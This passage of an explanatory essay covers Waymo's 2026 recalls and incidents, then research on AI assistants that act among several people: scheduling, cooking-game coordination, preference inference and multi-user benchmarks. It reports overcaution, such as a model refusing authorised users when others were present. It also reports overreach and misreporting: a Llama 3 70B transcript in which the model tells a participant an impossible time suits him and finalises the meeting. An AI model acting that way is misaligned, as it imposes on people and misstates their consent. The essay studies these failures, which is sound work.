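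In April 2026 Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is another conflict between rules.

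A poor forecast of other drivers could have contributed to the second. A passenger on 18 May told reporters that the car "started freaking out" near a merge, according to The Washington Times (2026). The filing does not identify the hazards, but if they were merging cars, the planner may have predicted that their drivers would leave it too little room and chosen the coned-off lane as safer. A failure can look similar without involving any forecast of people. In another recall that spring, Waymo cars on faster roads could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

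By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had new software that was better at recognising construction zones and gave them higher priority. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police on a freeway in San Francisco.

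California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson for the department called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, the second such halt of the year according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its recall over closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles and has no permanent remedy yet, so for now Waymo prevents further incidents by keeping the cars off freeways.

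The police encounter is closer to a failure to understand people. The officers were running a traffic break, which Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to clear the road ahead for a crew. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around, until the police blocked the shoulder too.

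Human drivers stay behind a weaving patrol car because they take the weaving as an order. Even a forecast of the car's position accurate to the centimetre would have shown only a slow vehicle moving from side to side, with a gap opening on the shoulder. The most likely cause is therefore a misread instruction, although a planner that expected the officers to react to its manoeuvre would also have expected them to close the gap.

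A second recall, also filed in November, concerns junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until the officer was temporarily hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November. The car needed to retain the officer's directions when it could no longer detect the officer, which is a different task from predicting where the officer would walk.

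None of the forecasts discussed so far covers a person whom the sensors have yet to detect. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. A planner can allow for undetected people only by treating the space behind a parked car as possibly occupied and slowing down, and near a school at drop-off time there may be dozens of such spaces. NHTSA's investigators will have to establish whether the car had slowed enough.

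### Making the cars more decisive

After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages but no longer suited the size of the fleet.

This is a limited form of assertiveness, because a car that requests fewer confirmations doesn't necessarily accept smaller gaps or rely on other drivers to brake. But fewer of its decisions are checked, so the change is an improvement only if the car's own decisions are good enough.

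Critics have observed cars that seem too pushy as well as cars that stall. The complaints that CNN reviewed include failures to yield to pedestrians and close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren and wheelchair users in San Francisco. Waymo answered that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Neither the complaints nor Waymo's reply shows whether the cars have become more aggressive. Answering that would require knowing how many encounters the cars had with pedestrians before and after each software change, and in what share of them the pedestrian had to give way.

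The filing attributes the freeway incidents to causes other than the promise to drive more decisively, and the school bus problem began months before the power cut. The school bus problem does, however, show the risk of favoring traffic flow. Between September and December 2025, the same fleet failed to wait for school buses and waited unnecessarily at dark junctions. Making every car a little bolder might have helped at the junctions, but it would not have protected children getting off the buses.

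### What crash rates leave out

The overall crash record is very good. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, Fortune reported that November. A list of alarming incidents doesn't outweigh that difference in judging how often people get hurt.

An injury rate omits incidents in which no one is hurt. At two million miles a week, the 12 school bus citations fell within roughly 14 million miles of driving, or about one for every 1.2 million miles. None of the related incidents involved a collision, so even a hundred of them would not change an analysis of injury crashes. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions either.

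The crash rate also leaves out delay. If a stalled car blocks a lane for 12 minutes and delays 40 drivers by an average of six minutes each, they lose four hours in total, and a delay to an ambulance in the queue may matter far more. Blocking can also lead to injuries. A cyclist is suing Waymo over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered in a collision with its cars, which were blocking a bike lane. To measure freezing, Waymo or a regulator would have to publish how often the cars stop unnecessarily, for how long, and how many people they hold up.

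The overall crash rate also can't show whether other drivers run into the back of cautious driverless cars unusually often. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, and in ten of them another driver hits their car from behind. A driverless fleet with 18 injury crashes over the same distance has 82% fewer. But if the driverless car was hit from behind in 12 of those 18, that kind of crash is 20% more common than with human drivers. Finding out would require separate counts of these crashes and a record of whether the driverless car had braked for a real hazard.

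## Assistants that act among many people

A software assistant that books meetings, edits a shared document or answers in a group chat also acts in a space it shares with other people. It can't physically run into anyone, but it can still freeze or intrude. An overcautious assistant gives up or keeps asking for permission when people would have accommodated it. An overreaching one takes up other people's time or attention, or makes decisions that are theirs to make, because it wrongly predicts that they won't mind. Researchers have begun to test for these failures directly, though mostly in games, on recorded conversations or with simulated users.

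### A meeting for twelve people

Suppose an assistant has to find a meeting time for 12 people. There are 20 possible slots, and each person is free in each slot with a probability of 0.7, independently of everyone else. If the assistant treats calendars as fixed, the expected number of slots that suit everyone is

$$20 \times 0.7^{12} \approx 0.28.$$

At least one such slot exists only about 24% of the time, so the assistant usually reports that no meeting is possible.

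But people can often move what is in their calendars. Suppose they would move two thirds of their conflicts if someone asked. The chance that a person is free, or could be, rises to 0.9, and the expected number of workable slots becomes

$$20 \times 0.9^{12} \approx 5.6.$$

The overcautious assistant made the independence assumption when it forecast who would be available without accounting for the effect of its own request. More accurate calendars would not have helped, just as a perfect forecast of people who ignore a robot does not open a gap for it.

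An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and assume that people can move every conflicting commitment. All 20 slots then look acceptable, and a meeting in the average slot overrides 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 commitments that people can't move, such as a medical appointment.

An assistant can avoid both mistakes by asking selectively. About 83% of the time, at least one slot has no more than one conflict. If no slot is free but one has a single conflict, the assistant can ask the person who has that conflict. This one question raises the chance of success from 24% to nearly two in three. Asking about every conflict in every slot would take 72 questions on average.

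### Learning to cook with people

The best experimental evidence that an agent's model of its partner matters comes from a cooking game. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it for 20 points. They have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

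Agents for games such as Go learn largely through self-play, practising against copies of themselves. In a purely competitive game, an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help an agent that has planned for the worst, but in a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected mistake hurts both players. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent makes a move that will earn 8 points if its partner gives the best reply, but the partner replies differently and the team gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

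The researchers recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, with 12 to 17 usable games for each, and trained a neural network on the recordings to serve as a human model. One agent practised with this model, a second learned through self-play, and a third practised within a population of other agents. Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01).

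The agents trained without a human model made both kinds of mistake. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, and stood waiting for its partner to deliver the soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. Carroll and colleagues report these as informal observations, without counts. They also noticed people learning an agent's habits and working around them, which may be why the human model helped less with real people than in simulation.

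A human model can also backfire. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that did well with an exact model of its simulated partner, but got stuck in loops and could do much worse with a model trained on recordings of different people.

Later studies trained agents with a wider range of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only the agent trained to handle several conventions beat that score (p = 0.045).

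Carroll and colleagues had also suggested that self-play might work better if an agent had to learn many kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study by Jha and others has since found this to be true. Zhang and colleagues vary both the kitchens and the partners. Their agent also learns to predict what the game will look like after each of its actions, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. In a test with 73 people and two kitchens, it scored higher than five other agents, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens and it had not. The participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to interfere.

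Zhang and colleagues trained this agent without any recordings of people. An agent may therefore not need an accurate model of human players if it has practised with enough partners that behave differently from it. The evidence comes from tests with real people, but in a game where both players share one score.

People who share a home or an office often want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from the same game. A person who dislikes onions sets out to cook tomato soup, although it takes many more moves than onion soup. An agent that has practised only with partners who make onion soup spoils the plan.

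### Mistaking what people want

An assistant that infers people's preferences from their behaviour needs a human model to connect the two. Suppose somebody accepts every meeting at 8 a.m. If the model assumes that people accept only what suits them, the assistant will conclude that this person likes early meetings and book more of them. But the person may be accepting them because they can't refuse their manager. The model can also make the assistant too cautious. If somebody has never moved their Friday afternoon appointment, the assistant may treat it as fixed when nobody has ever asked them to move it.

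*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) works out how much such errors can affect the preferences a machine infers from a person's actions. Let $\theta^*$ be the person's true preferences, $\pi^*$ the probabilities with which they choose each action, and $\tilde\pi$ the model's version of those probabilities. The learner picks the preferences $\tilde\theta$ that make the observed actions most probable under $\tilde\pi$. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$.

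The first result is that, when actions can vary continuously, a human model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead a machine to infer preferences with a squared error more than half the largest possible. But the proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

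The second result applies when behaviour changes smoothly with preferences:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition requires that if making chocolate more attractive leads someone to prefer it to vanilla, making it even more attractive doesn't switch them back. With $c = 2$, an average divergence of 0.04 limits the typical error in preferences to 0.2, and a divergence of 0.01 limits it to 0.1.

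Hong and colleagues tested this with recordings of ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect piloting inferred the wrong landing spot. The error shrank as the researchers made the learner's model more like the real players. This is good evidence that improving a human model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect. It doesn't guarantee good decisions, though, because in some situations a small error in the inferred preferences leads to a large error in what the machine does.

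*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming people are rational apart from random errors, when they were in fact biased in some other way, impaired inference far more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they never consider a distant one, and a model that assumes only random errors wrongly infers that the distant reward can't be much better. An assistant that reads people's calendars could make the same mistake. People accept meetings weeks ahead because those weeks still look empty, and the assistant could infer that they have time to spare. Applying the finding to assistants is an inference, since neither paper tested an assistant with several users.

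### Several people with different wishes

Even an assistant that knew everyone's preferences would have to decide whose to follow. In an assistance game, a machine acts for a person without knowing at first what that person wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to several people, with a machine that tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

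An assistant that adds up people's payoffs gives them a reason to mislead it. Suppose Ana values a meeting on Tuesday at 6 and one on Thursday at 5, while Ben values them at 2 and 5. The assistant chooses Thursday, by 10 to 8. If Ana adds a false appointment on Thursday, her value for that day appears to be zero, and the assistant chooses Tuesday, by 8 to 5. Ana gains 1 and Ben loses 3. If everybody does this, the assistant becomes overcautious. In the scheduling example, false appointments that cut each person's chance of appearing free from 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the expected number of free slots from 0.28 to 0.04.

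One remedy is to ensure that people can mislead the machine only by first accepting a worse result for themselves. In Fickinger and colleagues' version, people begin by making choices that affect their own results, and the machine learns from those choices. In a second paper on these games, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describe a rule under which everyone does best by being honest, whatever the others do, and nobody can dictate the outcome. Gibbard's theorem, a result in voting theory, normally rules this out when there are more than two possible outcomes. These mathematical results may not carry over to an office, where people can make a false calendar entry with almost no loss to themselves.

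In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models with several simulated users at once. In one task, users sent instructions together, and instructions from users with more authority took priority. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when the instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Conflict may not fully explain the drop, because when the researchers removed the competing instructions, two of four models improved, one stayed level and one got worse.

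A second task shows how the presence of other people can make an assistant overcautious. The models had to give restricted information to authorised users and refuse everyone else. GPT-5.2 served authorised users 99.5% of the time when they were alone with it, but only 60% of the time when others were in the conversation. Its caution also had a benefit, because it leaked nothing to unauthorised users when authorised ones were present, whereas it leaked something in 32% of conversations with an attacker alone.

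The third task was to schedule a meeting. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases, and success rates fell as groups grew to as many as 20 people. Keeping track of separate people was evidently much harder than finding a time. When a single organiser answered for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models tested. For example, when all the constraints were available from the start, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 94.4% with a single organiser.

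In one transcript, an older model, Llama 3 70B, clearly overreached. A participant named Rupert explained that because of critical system maintenance, he could only attend at 11:00 or 14:00 on Wednesday. The model announced a consensus on 10:30, told Rupert that this time worked for him too, and finalised the meeting. The success rate doesn't show how common such cases are, because it counts scheduling an impossible meeting and failing to agree on any time as the same failure. The rate also fell by 3 to 28 points when Yang and colleagues used a weaker language model to play the simulated users.

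Acting on one person's word can harm others in more serious ways. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built for one user but affect other people. Some assistants accepted superficial signs of identity as proof that they were dealing with their owner. In one case, an impostor got an assistant to broadcast false claims about another person. In another, an invalid approval led to an actual booking. Scheduling assistants also committed to plans before they knew whether everyone could attend.

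Checking with more people would prevent some of this, but it would also give them more work. One of the reviewed studies includes a warning that an assistant's requests for information can burden colleagues and hold up their work. Chen and colleagues found no evaluation of that burden, so the warning is only plausible. The backlog of confirmation requests from Waymo's taxis during the San Francisco power cut is a better-documented example, although those requests went to paid staff. Researchers had implemented or tested responses to only 32 (27.1%) of the 118 risks in the review.

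### When to speak in a group

In a group chat, the shared space is the conversation, and an assistant can interrupt it or miss its chance to contribute. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, about research topics or plans for trips and events. Afterwards, participants wrote 384 factual messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed, and marked the ideal, earliest acceptable and latest acceptable moments to send each one. The researchers then gave the messages to 15 language models, which went through the conversations turn by turn and decided when to send them.

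The models sent 46.4% of the messages before any participant would have found them acceptable, and only 1.0% too late. They chose a participant's ideal moment 19.0% of the time. This rose to 57.8% when they could read the whole conversation before choosing, so they could usually recognise a good moment in hindsight. Reading five turns ahead raised it only to 22.4%.

The task itself makes speaking too early more likely, because a model decides again at every turn and its first yes is final. If the right moment comes at turn 25 and the model has a 3% chance of a mistaken yes at each of the 24 earlier turns, the message will come too early about half the time. People who had not taken part in the conversations faced the same difficulty and were early in 39.7% of cases. But the models' written reasoning points to a further problem. In 92.8% of cases, they justified speaking only by the message's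 relevance to the current turn, and they explicitly considered waiting in just 0.14%. Isele's merging planner, by contrast, compares a gap with the ones that may follow it.

Other assistants stay silent too often. Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026), in *Speak for Me*, built an assistant that stands in for someone who can't attend a meeting. They tested it on recordings of 137 meetings, removing one participant and checking whether the assistant would make that person's points. A version that relied on a prompt and the transcript stayed silent at 51.4% of the openings to speak, compared with 2.5% for a version that also kept a structured record of open questions, people's positions and who had the floor. Giving the assistant a longer transcript did not have the same effect.

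The new version stayed silent less often and made the right point at 52.2% of the openings, up from 26.1%. These figures imply that its unhelpful contributions also doubled, with the share of openings at which it spoke without making the right point, or merely repeated something, rising from about 22% to 45%. Training a model for restraint has the opposite effect. In *When2Speak* (2026), four models trained to judge when to join a discussion interrupted at less than 1% of the turns where they should have stayed silent, but they spoke at only 21% to 26% of the turns where they should have spoken.

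These tests show that both failures occur, but they can't measure all of the consequences, because the people in a recorded conversation don't respond to the assistant, just as recorded pedestrians don't respond to a robot. The tests can't show, for example, whether a message that seems premature would have led the group to a better decision, or whether one that seems well timed would have ended a useful argument.

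### How far the analogy with navigation goes

The more specific remedies from navigation remain untested for shared calendars and similar tasks. With conditional prediction, an assistant would estimate how each person would respond to each proposed time. This would probably help, but data on past requests are biased, because people mostly ask colleagues they expect to agree. Tracking confidence in the human model could also help, for instance if the assistant asked more questions after a wrong guess. No study covered here has compared such a scheduling assistant with one that treats calendars as fixed. Nor has any followed an office for months to see whether people start protecting their time with false appointments, as pedestrians may grow bolder around cars that always stop.

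An assistant also has options that a robot in a corridor mostly lacks. It can ask a precise question, offer a choice of three times instead of imposing one, or place a provisional hold that expires if somebody objects. Navigation is hard largely because the robot has to infer within a second or two what someone will do, whereas an assistant arranging a meeting for next week has time to wait for a reply. Some actions are easy to undo only until people act on them. An assistant can withdraw an invitation, but it can't restore a medical appointment that someone has already cancelled to attend the meeting. It therefore makes sense to get firm answers before asking anyone to cancel anything.

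People have less chance to react to an assistant than diners had with the cafeteria robot, which they could see coming and step aside for, because nobody can watch an assistant compare time slots. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) addresses this in Overcooked by drawing arrows on the screen to show where the agent will probably go next. A scheduling assistant could similarly list the times it is considering and what each would require people to move, though it is again an inference that this would lead to better meetings.

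Overcaution is also harder to notice in an assistant. A robot that stops in a corridor gets in somebody's way, and people complain. But if an assistant reports that no time suits everyone, a colleague who would have moved a meeting never finds out. Khan and colleagues could count missed openings only because the recordings contained what the absent person had said. A company that relied on complaints would learn about double bookings and interruptions but not about meetings that should have happened, so it would probably make its assistant too cautious.

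The most important difference between a robot in a corridor and an assistant is consent. People in a corridor expect strangers to make small adjustments for one another, so a robot that correctly predicts that someone will step aside usually wrongs nobody. But an assistant has no right to take someone's free evening without asking, even if it correctly predicts that they would give it up. People may also comply because they are junior, or because the assistant has already told everyone else the time is settled. Counting their compliance as a successful prediction would teach the assistant to impose on them again.

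Even gathering the information for a better forecast can intrude on people. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested assistants that share a virtual room with two users. Giving the assistants both users' profiles helped them respond about the right person, but also made them more likely to use details the person had not mentioned in the conversation. An assistant could therefore tell one user something the other had never chosen to reveal.
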